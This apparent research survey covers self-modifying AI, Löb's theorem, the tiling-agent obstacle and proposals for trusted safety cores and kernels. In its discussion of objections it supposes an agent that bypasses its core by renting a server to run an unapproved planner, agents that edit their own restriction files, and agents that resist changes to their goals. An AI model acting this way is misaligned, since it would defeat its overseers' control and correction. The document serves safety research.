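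The justification for the core is a regret bound, which people prove before they switch it on. Regret is the difference between the total reward of the best strategy in some comparison class and the total reward the agent actually gets:

R(T) = (best total over T days) − (agent's total over T days).

Suppose someone proves that R(T) is at most 10√T. After 10,000 days, the agent has lost at most 1,000 in total, or an average of 0.1 a day. After a million days, the average loss is at most 0.01 a day. The bound guarantees that the core's way of choosing among the programs in the envelope will do nearly as well as the best strategy in the long run, but it guarantees nothing about any particular program.

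A complete model of the world wouldn't fit inside a small core, so Kosoy has the core use incomplete models, each of which describes some pattern in the world and leaves the rest open. The bound applies if the world contains patterns that the core can represent. Kosoy hopes that the core can use simple patterns to learn about a larger class with the help of the envelope.

Regret bounds normally assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is a serious limitation here. An agent that learns by trial and error may try a program that bankrupts the firm on the third day, and a guarantee about its average performance over a million days is then useless. A verifier that requires a proof before a program is installed would avoid this, but it would allow far fewer programs.

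### A kernel outside the agent

All these designs build the core into the AI. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) instead puts it in a separate process and uses it to control what the agent does rather than how the agent changes. The design is for "escapable" systems, which are agents with enough access to the computer they run on to get around their own controls. Many current agents can run commands and edit files, and some can edit the files that contain their restrictions.

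The kernel has to have four properties:

- It runs in a different process from the agent.
- It rules on each action before the agent takes it, and there is no other path to the action.
- It fails closed, so that a request it can't decide is refused, and nothing gets through if the kernel stops working.
- It leaves signed evidence of its decisions outside the agent's reach.

In the delivery firm, the kernel might hold the only password for the system that sends routes to drivers. The agent could rewrite its planner, its proposer and any judge of its own, but it would still have to ask the kernel to send a route. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* says that no known system on the market claims this role without letting the agent decide whether to call the control.

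A machine-checked proof shows that the kernel's decision function, in the version that runs, always fails closed. This guarantee is similar to seL4's and has similar limits, but it covers a much smaller piece of code. The proof doesn't show that the firm gave the password to nobody else, or that the rules for approving routes are good. An agent whose planner has become steadily worse can keep sending bad routes as long as each is within the rules.

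### When an agent has reason to keep its goal

Locking the criterion matters less if the agent has no reason to change it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues (2016) found that whether an agent has such a reason depends on how it values its future, and they distinguished three kinds of agent.

A hedonistic agent scores each future day by the utility function it will have on that day. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how changing itself would affect its later behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that effect.

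Suppose a delivery agent expects to score 0.6 points a day for its deliveries over the next hundred days. It could instead rewrite its utility function to give 1 point a day whatever happens, and it would then stop delivering.

| Agent | Value it puts on keeping its goal | Value it puts on the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident while doing something else. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because a hundred days without deliveries are worth nothing by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal plan makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original goal.

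The Gödel machine belongs with the realistic agents. Schmidhuber considers whether it might switch to a bogus utility function that would give it huge rewards, and answers that it would first have to prove that the switch is useful according to its present utility function.

The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly, and no real agent does. An agent that predicts badly can damage its own goal by mistake, so it may have reason to want a lock. The theorem also implies that an agent has a reason to keep a bad goal, and so to resist if the firm tries to make its criterion count late deliveries.

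### Objections to a fixed core

That last case is one form of the common objection that a fixed core preserves any mistake in its criterion. A criterion that was right at the start can also become wrong. If a new law limits drivers to eight hours, the verifier in the earlier example will keep accepting planners that assign nine.

Researchers have mostly set this problem aside. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish improvement against a fixed, external evaluator from improvement in which the system also changes its standards. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the first kind. They note that their classification takes the objective as given and doesn't record whether the criterion is still the right one.

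Designers can reduce the risk by freezing only a narrow criterion. "No route longer than the legal limit" is much easier to get right than a complete statement of what the firm wants, and a mistake in it does less harm. But a narrow criterion also guarantees less. The planner would keep drivers within their hours but could still send them all to the wrong town.

Another objection is that the core soon becomes the weakest reasoner in the system, because the proposer improves with every change while the core, which judges those changes, stays the same. This need not matter when a proof can settle whether a change meets the criterion, as long as the core has no faults like the ones that led two Lean checkers to accept a false proof.

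The objection is much stronger when a proof can't settle whether the criterion is met. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that systems use to improve themselves, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated gains follow this ranking. A weaker fixed judge, such as a language model that grades proposals, may work well for a while and then receive proposals it can't understand. Replacing it with a better model would require changing the core.

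An agent might also bypass the core without changing it. The delivery program could rent a server, run an unapproved planner on it and text the resulting routes to the drivers, leaving the core and the approved planner it protects unchanged. Even the Gödel machine has this gap at first, because check() governs changes to its software, while the program that deals with the outside world can act without a proof. Steunebrink told MIRI that building a successor has its own dangers, since a successor that is both flawed and powerful may be impossible to halt.

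The usual reply is to have the core approve or reject actions as well as code changes, as the verifier and the unfireable kernel do. The program then can't rent the server without approval. But it may have good reasons to rent servers, and the core has to distinguish those requests from one meant for building a new system. Many actions that each look harmless can also produce a new system together. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would at least try to build only successors that serve its present goal, though it might not succeed.

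Finally, the core may need repair, and whoever can repair it is then part of the trusted base. If the firm's engineers can install a new verifier, the guarantee depends on their judgement, their passwords, the tools they write it with, and how much they rely on the agent's reports of faults in the core.

A firm can reduce how much it has to trust the repair procedure by restricting what the procedure can do. For example, it could let one engineer lower the nine-hour limit but require an outside review before anyone raises it or alters the verifier's code. A mistaken or dishonest engineer could then make the core too strict but never too lax. The core would have to recheck the planner in use whenever the limit fell, since that planner's proof only covers nine hours. If that planner failed and no other passed, the firm would have no routes until somebody found a planner that did.

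## The Löbian obstacle

The Gödel machine and the suggester-verifier design both require a program to prove that its replacement is good enough. If the replacement will also act on proofs, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the program can prove about it.

### Löb's theorem

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, and we can code strings as numbers, so T can express "T proves φ" as a statement about numbers. We write this statement as □φ. A reflection principle for T is a statement of the form

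□φ → φ,

or "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who believes that T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, should accept all such statements. Löb's theorem limits which of them T can prove:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

For example, let φ be "the new planner never assigns a route longer than nine hours". If T can't prove φ, it also can't prove the reflection principle for φ, which is that if φ is provable in T, then φ is true. If T can prove φ, it can easily prove the reflection principle too, but the principle is unnecessary because T already proves φ.

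The proof of the theorem uses three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can check the proof by calculation.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). In words, if "φ implies ψ" and φ both have proofs, then ψ has one.
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

It also uses Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences. For any φ, the method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if L has a proof, then φ". If T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves each of the following.

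1. L → (□L → φ). This is half of the equivalence: if L is true, then a proof of L would make φ true.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Step 1 has a proof, by fact (a).
3. □L → □(□L → φ). If L has a proof, we can combine it with step 1 to get a proof of "if L has a proof, then φ". This is fact (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). If L has a proof, and "L has a proof" has one too, then φ has a proof. This is fact (b) again.
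5. □L → □□L. If L has a proof, then "L has a proof" has one too, by fact (c).
6. □L → □φ. Steps 4 and 5 together mean that if L has a proof, so does φ.
7. □L → φ. By our assumption, a proof of φ makes φ true, so a proof of L does as well.
8. L. Step 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L. T has just proved L, so by fact (a) it proves that L has a proof.
10. φ. This follows from steps 7 and 9.

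The argument uses the assumption only at step 7. Without it, T can prove that if L is provable then φ is provable, but it can't infer φ from φ's provability.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be "0 = 1". Since this is false, the reflection principle for it amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", that is, that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it can't prove that it is.

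We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of φ. Since adding "φ is false" makes T inconsistent only if T proves φ, the enlarged theory in effect proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI. They considered agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn. They called this tiling because the agents form a repeating pattern. The most straightforward way of designing such agents fails, and this failure is called the Löbian obstacle.

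Suppose a first agent and its successor both reason in T, and each takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action serves the goal. G(b) means "action b serves the goal".

1. The first agent reads the successor's code and proves that, for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □G(b).
2. Building the successor is itself an action, so the first agent needs a proof that it serves the goal. It therefore has to show that, for every b, if the successor takes b, then G(b).
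3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □G(b) → G(b) for every b the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves G(b) for every such b.

In the delivery program, the goal might be to keep drivers within nine hours, and b might be a route sheet for next Tuesday. The first agent can prove that any sheet the successor issues will come with a proof that it is legal. But to conclude in T that the sheet will be legal, the agent would first have to prove that every sheet the successor could issue is legal, including one with a fifteen-hour route.

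The successor may be an exact copy of the first agent. Fallenstein and Soares treat even leaving the code unchanged as a choice of successor, so an agent that has to justify this choice may be unable to do so.

Their suggester-verifier agent has the same problem. Suppose it reuses last week's routes by default, and takes another action only if it can prove in T that the action is at least as good. Engineers would conclude that a new agent of this kind can't do worse than its default, and they would be right if T is sound. To repeat this argument in T, the old agent needs T's reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available.

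The first agent could avoid this problem by predicting and checking each of its successor's actions. That works for a simple successor, but the purpose of building a better one is often to find plans the first agent couldn't. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares discuss how an agent can reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than it is. The agent has to rely on general facts about how its successor chooses, such as that it acts only on proofs.

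The same difficulty arises without any self-modification. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine M that may take an action once it has verified a sentence A. M reasons in a theory T and builds an assistant to look for proofs in T. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M can conclude only that A has a proof, even though the assistant reasons correctly within T and M can verify this. M must therefore fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already conclude that the check will succeed. A similar problem arises without an assistant if M can prove that a proof of A exists but the proof is too long to write out.

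One might let M act if it proves either A or □A. Weaver points out that this leaves other cases unresolved. M might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. Or M might need to know that A(n) is true for every number n, but be able to prove only that each A(n) has a proof. M can't infer the first from the second. For example, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". T can prove that each A(n) has a proof, because either n isn't such a code, and a calculation confirms this, or it is, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then prove that A(n) is true for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

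The obstacle doesn't block every change. Suppose the new program only has to do at least as well as the old one, and it differs by using a faster sorting method that gives the same output. The agent can justify the change by proving that both programs would make the same decisions, without claiming that T is sound. Milawa's test for new checkers avoids the obstacle in a similar way. The obstacle arises when the new program might make different decisions.

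### Ten handovers and then none

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus every reflection principle for T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each theory's new axioms are about proofs in the theory below it, not its own proofs.

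An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. The agent proves that the successor will act only on proofs in T₉, uses the extra axioms of T₁₀ to conclude that whatever T₉ proves is true, and infers that the successor's actions will serve the goal. The successor can approve one that uses T₈ in the same way. After ten handovers, the agent uses T₀, which has no theory below it in the series, so that agent can't approve another successor by this argument.

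An agent that started at T₁₀ and rewrote itself once a week would be stuck after ten weeks. Fallenstein and Soares, whose own example starts at T₇, don't find this solution particularly satisfactory. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ only delays the end. An agent could also start with a theory that includes all the numbered ones, but its first successor would have to use some particular Tₙ and would have n handovers left. Logicians can continue the series far past the finite numbers, but every descent through it still ends after finitely many steps.

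Each successor is also a weaker reasoner than the agent that built it. Suppose T₀ is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Goodstein sequences are made up of whole numbers and follow a simple rule. They usually grow enormously, but they always reach zero eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches zero for any particular starting number, but not for all of them at once. T₁ can prove the general statement because it can show that each case has a proof in T₀ and that whatever T₀ proves is true. The agent therefore loses the ability to prove this true theorem at the tenth handover, when it moves from T₁ to T₀.

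### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent a theory that includes every reflection principle for itself would not solve the problem. Such a theory is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, so the agent could use it to prove that any action is acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this failure with a simple example, the procrastination paradox.

An agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation tomorrow, with the same code. It reasons as follows:

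1. If I wait, then tomorrow I will either press the button or find a proof that it is fine to wait again.
2. If I press it, the goal is achieved.
3. If I find such a proof, then what it proves is true, so the button will still get pressed at some point.
4. Either way the button will get pressed, so it is fine to wait today.

The agent waits. It reasons the same way the next day and every day after that, so nobody ever presses the button.

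The third step relies on the reflection principle. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't take this step, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent that starts with T₁₀ and moves down one theory a day can delay at most ten times, because at T₀ it can no longer trust tomorrow's version to press the button.

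A designer might instead use an endless series of theories in which each proves the soundness of the next, so that no theory has to prove its own soundness directly. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if the theories in such a series extend Peano arithmetic, they all have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which a theory's axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). These theories can be consistent, but they must prove something false about the ordinary numbers. An agent that used one might prove that somebody presses the button on some day n, where n is larger than every ordinary number and so the day never comes.

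The paradox can also arise when agents use probabilities. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a series of agents that can consult an idealised device about what they and later agents will do. Each agent must press a button unless it assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it, in which case it can do as it likes. Suppose the probability that a given agent or a later one presses the button were below 1. The probability for the later agents alone would then also be below 1, so the given agent would have to press the button, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. Since this holds for every agent in the series, each is certain that a later agent will press the button, and so none of them has to press it.

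One commenter discussing this example objected that the agents' reasoning is invalid because it shows that each agent passes the job to the next, but not that the chain ever ends. If the agents live in a finite universe or have a built-in countdown, the last one can't pass the job on, so it presses the button. Another commenter doubted that anyone could keep passing a job on forever in real life.

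A goal that rewards acting sooner would also help. If pressing the button is worth 1 today and 0.99 tomorrow, the agent can see that waiting is worse. But not every goal discounts the future. An agent that wants humanity to survive indefinitely may not agree that extinction would hardly matter if it came late enough.

### What a fixed core changes

A judge that nobody ever replaces doesn't need to prove its own soundness. The proof that the delivery firm's new planner keeps to the nine-hour limit is about the planner's code, not what T can prove. Löb's theorem also doesn't stop the engineers who examined the verifier from believing that T is sound.

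The program may still have to rely on what the judge will approve in the future. Suppose a customer offers the firm a two-year contract with a large fine if any driver goes over nine hours. The program may sign only if it can prove in T that the firm will never have to pay. It expects to replace its planner many times in those two years. It can prove this:

Every planner that the judge installs has a proof in T that it keeps to nine hours.

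But it needs this:

Every planner that the judge installs keeps to nine hours.

To get from "T proves this statement" to "this statement is true", the AI needs the reflection principle for T, which it doesn't have. So it must turn down the contract, even though the judge won't change during the two years and the engineers would happily sign.

Whether the judge runs into the same problem depends on how much its criterion covers. A fixed judge avoids the obstacle if the criterion is only that this planner keeps to nine hours. If the criterion also covers all later planners, the suggester has to show that the judge's later approvals will be right, and the obstacle comes back with the first change. The Gödel machine uses the broader kind of criterion, total future reward.

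A fixed judge does make the problem with the contract easier to get around. The engineers could let the program use T₁ to decide about contracts while the judge still uses T₀ to check planners. The program could then prove that every planner the judge approves will keep to the limit. Since the judge always uses T₀, there could be any number of handovers. But the judge wouldn't accept the program's proof, so the engineers would have to let the program make decisions about signing without the judge's approval.

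### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

The main argument for worrying about the obstacle is that a self-improving system might change itself a very large number of times. Any change could introduce a serious error, so the system would need to be nearly certain that each one was safe. A careful person whose mind ran as software might manage a dozen small edits to it using ordinary judgement, but she would be unlikely to get through a billion without a disaster. Proof is the best-known way to reach such near-certainty about a program.

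She also couldn't study the design of the billionth version in advance, since it would use ideas that nobody has had yet. She would have to argue that each version will build only safe successors because the version before it made sure of that. Löb's theorem blocks the most direct way of turning this argument into a proof.

Fallenstein and Soares think self-improving systems will probably use some kind of formal logic when they need to be very confident about source code, because source code is a mathematical object. They agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a system's changes to itself should carry proofs, and that progress in verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting.

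Even if changes should come with proofs, the obstacle may not matter much for changes whose effects the present system can follow in detail. Engineers already verify complicated programs without proving that their logic is sound, and a self-modifying system could likewise stick to changes that are easy to analyse. The nine-hour planner is an example. This approach doesn't help with a successor that will choose its own methods and build further successors, unless designers can restrict it enough to make those choices predictable.

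Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. This addresses another objection, that the original theorem is about theories with unlimited room for proofs, while real computers have limited time and memory. Given Critch's result, those limits don't remove the problem by themselves.

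A more serious objection is that the obstacle applies to agents that act only on proofs, which systems that learn from data don't do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) credit Armstrong with pointing out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would approve their successors. An agent that is 99.9% sure its successor will be right can accept the successor without a reflection principle. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, but it can't be used to check whether the 99.9% is justified.

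Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems to arise without formal proof. Their evidence is a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle, but turned out to face the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The example shows that using probabilities isn't enough on its own. It is weaker evidence about systems trained on data, which aren't built around statements about their own correctness and often have goals with deadlines.

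Finally, designers could prevent a system from changing its highest level, as in Kosoy's design, which has a fixed learning core. This is a reasonable way to avoid solving the general problem, as long as the system stays inside that design.

But a program that the core learns to run might build a successor elsewhere, as the delivery program could by renting a server. If the program tried to prove this successor safe, it would face the same obstacle as the first agent.

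## Ways of trusting a successor despite Löb's theorem

An agent that acts only on proofs can prove that its successor will have a safety proof for each action it takes, but it can't conclude from this that the actions will be safe. Some ways around this problem require only a slightly weaker conclusion. Others change the logic, use probabilities in place of proofs, or test the successor only up to a limit.

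### Weaker demands in the same logic

An endless series of theories goes wrong if each one vouches for everything the next one proves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents discusses series that never end but demand less. In a version that Benja Fallenstein devised, the theory Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

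For any particular n, Tₙ proves the condition by calculation, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore hand over to one that uses T₁, which can hand over to one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose T₁ proves that no driver in a simulated firm ever goes over nine hours. If a driver went over on day 500, T₁ could also prove that by calculating what happens up to day 500, so T₁ would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T₁ is consistent, no driver ever goes over. This doesn't work for "somebody will eventually press the button", because calculating what happens up to a given day can't refute it.

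The condition about ZFC keeps the series consistent. If ZFC contained a contradiction and N was the first number to code one, the condition in T_N would be false, so T_N would add nothing to Peano arithmetic and would be consistent. The axiom of the theory before it would then be true, so that theory would be consistent too, and so on down to T₀. ZFC can prove all this. If some Tₙ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify that by calculation and so prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC could prove its own consistency only if it was inconsistent. Anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent should therefore believe the same of every Tₙ.

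The drawback is that the agent can justify each handover when the time comes, but can't prove that all the theories in the chain are consistent, because they include its own. Its reason for trusting its successor is also unrelated to what the successor does.

Parametric polymorphism, from the same paper, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory K contains a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, but it never reveals which. For every statement φ about κ, it has the axiom:

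If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

This is a reflection principle that loses one step each time the agent uses it. Suppose the delivery program replaces itself weekly and needs to prove that no driver will go over nine hours in the next κ weeks.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is more than 0, the program checks this week's routes directly.
3. Next week's program will act only after proving in K that the κ weeks from then will be safe.
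4. By the axiom, at least κ − 1 weeks from then will be safe.
5. This week and the κ − 1 weeks after it make κ weeks.

The successor can use the same argument with the same theory, so the theories don't have to get weaker from one successor to the next. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because K never proves its own full reflection principle. For example, K proves that it is consistent if κ is more than 0, but it can't prove that κ is more than 0.

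We can check from outside K that it is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition is false. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then everything K proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the axioms state when κ is 6. The same step works for every number. The engineers can therefore conclude that drivers will be safe for any number of weeks, although the program can only prove that they will be safe for κ weeks.

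The agents must be able to divide the criterion into steps. If the goal is that somebody presses the button within κ days, the agent has to press it today, since κ might be 0. That avoids the procrastination paradox, but it also prevents the agent from pursuing a goal that only requires something to happen eventually. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded such methods as ways around the obstacle that solve only part of the underlying puzzle.

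In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the idea in HOL4, a working proof assistant. They added an axiom to its logic asserting that a sufficiently large set exists, as Harrison had done with HOL Light. Whatever the ordinary logic proves is true inside that set. Their software then shows that a given statement φ means the same inside the set as outside, and produces the theorem "if φ is provable, then φ".

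The stronger logic can trust the weaker one, but it can't trust itself, so each further level of trust needs a larger set. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an endless hierarchy of such sets and used a variable for the number of levels, like κ in K. They called this approach "model polymorphism". Anyone who relies on it has to believe that all those sets exist, though most working mathematicians never need them.

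Kumar's team also tried to apply the method to Botworld, a simulated world in which robots can build and reprogram other robots. According to Kumar, as reported in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection turned out to be a massive undertaking. Kumar said the team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what the proof and a prototype agent would require, which suggests that it finished neither.

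### Logics that block the theorem

Another approach is to give up one of the principles on which Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend. Dan Willard gave up the principle that any two numbers have a product, and developed consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. These theories take subtraction and division as basic operations and define multiplication as the reverse of division, but they cannot prove that a product always exists.

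This matters because Gödel's method codes proofs as numbers, and the numbers soon become enormous. Starting with 10 and squaring repeatedly, thirty times in all, gives a number with about a billion digits. A theory that can't prove such numbers exist can't carry out Gödel's argument about its own proofs. Willard's theories can still include much ordinary mathematics, such as every theorem of Peano arithmetic stating that no number has some property that we can check by calculation.

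They are less useful to an agent that wants to trust its successor. The versions that keep addition prove only that no contradiction has a proof without intermediate lemmas. The earlier step from "T₁ is consistent" to "no driver goes over nine hours" is also a problem, because its usual justification needs large numbers that these theories can't prove exist.

Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds the notion of assertibility. A statement A is assertible, written Assert(A), if it has a perfect rational justification, which doesn't have to be a formal proof in any particular system. Weaver's axioms include A → Assert(A), so whatever is true is assertible. They leave out the "release principle", Assert(A) → A, and the law that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

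The release principle must be dropped because it leads to a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by Weaver's axiom and not assertible by its definition, so L is false. But by the release principle, if L is false, then it is not assertible, which makes L true.

Let S be a sound theory of arithmetic, and let S⁺ be S with these axioms and one that makes all of them assertible. Weaver proves two things:

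- S⁺ proves that whatever S⁺ proves is assertible.
- If A is a false statement of arithmetic, S⁺ never proves Assert(A).

Engineers can therefore let Weaver's machine M act when it proves Assert(A), rather than only when it proves A. If M's assistant finds a proof of A, M infers Assert(A) and acts without checking the proof. This rule also handles the two harder cases. If M proves "A, or A has a proof", either half implies Assert(A). If M proves that each A(n) has a proof, it infers that each A(n) is assertible, and another of Weaver's axioms then lets it infer that "A(n) is true for every n" is assertible.

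The method seems to work better for an assistant than for a line of successors. Suppose M and its successor both act on Assert(A). M knows only that the successor will have a proof of Assert(A), so it can infer Assert(Assert(A)) but needs the release principle to remove the extra layer. The engineers could let M act on two layers and its successor on one, but then ten layers would allow only about ten handovers. If every agent could act on any number of layers, M would know that its successor had used some number of layers but not which, and M's own proof must have a specific number.

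A third approach changes the rules for belief. The proof of Löb's theorem used self-reference and three facts about provability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief contain counterparts of all three facts. The third counterpart, called positive introspection, is that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Adding self-reference makes these logics inconsistent, because they also assume that knowledge is always true or that beliefs never contradict each other. Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. One instead requires an agent that believes φ to consider it possible that it knows φ, and the other requires only that the agent's evidence leaves this possible.

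An agent of this kind could believe that a route is legal without believing that it believes this, which seems a minor limitation. But both logics still contain a contradiction if they allow self-reference, as Ahrenbach thinks a logic for human-like agents should. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

1. Suppose the agent knows D. Knowledge is always true, so D is true, which means that the agent doesn't know D. The supposition therefore contradicts itself, and the agent doesn't know D.
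2. That is exactly the condition for D to be true, so D is true.
3. The logic has now proved D, and the agent knows whatever the logic proves. So the agent knows D, which contradicts the first step.

Richard Montague published essentially this argument in 1963, and it doesn't use positive introspection. It doesn't apply to the rules for belief, since beliefs can be false, but the rules for knowledge would need a further change to avoid it. Ahrenbach's logics also don't include actions or successors, so an agent couldn't use the logics to approve a handover until someone added both.

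### Probabilities in place of proofs

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász gave up certainty instead. Their agent assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence, including sentences about P itself. They proved that it can do this consistently while satisfying

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but it may not know them exactly. For example, let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.5". If P(H) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. P(H) must therefore be exactly 0.5, but the agent can't tell whether P(H) is exactly 0.5 or very slightly less.

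The principle applies to the agent's own beliefs with almost no error. But no computer can calculate P, and agents based on it still face the procrastination paradox.

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a computer can carry out, at least in principle. A logical inductor revises these probabilities each day as it computes more. We can think of them as prices at which traders buy and sell bets on the statements. The inductor sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

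Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor comes to trust its later self. Take a statement φₙ and a probability pₙ for each day n, both of which it can work out efficiently, and a later day f(n). Their self-trust theorem is

Eₙ[φₙ · Iₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Iₙ].

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Iₙ is 0 if the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day f(n) is pₙ or less, and rises to 1 as that probability goes slightly above pₙ. The sign ≳ means the left side may be smaller than the right, but only by an amount that tends to zero as n grows.

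On the assumption that its later self will give a statement a probability above 99%, the inductor gives the statement a probability of about 99% or more, without having to know what its later self will calculate. Suppose φₙ is "planner n keeps to nine hours", and the inductor gives an 80% probability to its later self being more than 99% sure of φₙ. Ignoring the narrow range where Iₙ is between 0 and 1, the inductor then gives a probability of at least about 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 that its later self will be that sure and the planner will keep to nine hours.

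The theorem does not limit how long the shortfall takes to become small. As Demski and colleagues point out, an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that relied on the theorem in its first year might have no protection. The theorem also concerns a later self that is the same program after more computing, whereas a successor may be a different program.

Finally, the theorem is about beliefs, not actions. An agent choosing between two successors needs to know what would happen under each, but it will install only one. If it always rejects one kind of successor, it may never get the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief about that kind.

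Demski and colleagues deal with actions directly in *Understanding Trust*. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. A version called UDT 1.1 chooses a single plan that covers every possible situation. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself if the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's reward depends only on its behaviour. For every plan that includes self-modification, another plan leads to the same behaviour without it, so it is just as good. But this result isn't very informative, because an agent that has already planned everything never has to trust its later decisions.

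The more interesting result is about UDT 1.0, which makes one decision at a time. Suppose the delivery agent loads a van on Monday and chooses a route on Tuesday. On Monday it could also rewrite itself so that it has to drive north on Tuesday. The proof that it has no reason to rewrite itself this way goes roughly as follows.

1. Because the environment is fair, the rewrite is worth the same as an action that looks just like it from outside, followed by a decision to drive north on Tuesday.
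2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action and a Tuesday route.
3. The agent knows that it will choose Tuesday's route by maximising expected utility, and it expects this to do as well as the best combination.
4. So the best Monday action that leaves the route open is worth at least as much as the rewrite.

The proof assumes that the two decisions don't interfere with each other. Demski and colleagues give an example in which they do. An agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and the second time it can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and would do better to rewrite itself.

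The third step needs the even stronger assumption that the agent knows how good its chosen route will be, even if it doesn't know which route it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also assume that each rewrite changes exactly one later decision and can't cause another rewrite.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about knowing the value of later choices. The theorem it starts from, cited there as DHR25, is the one above about UDT 1.0. If the agent's estimate in the third step can be wrong by ε, then

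value of the rewrite ≤ value of the best action without it + ε.

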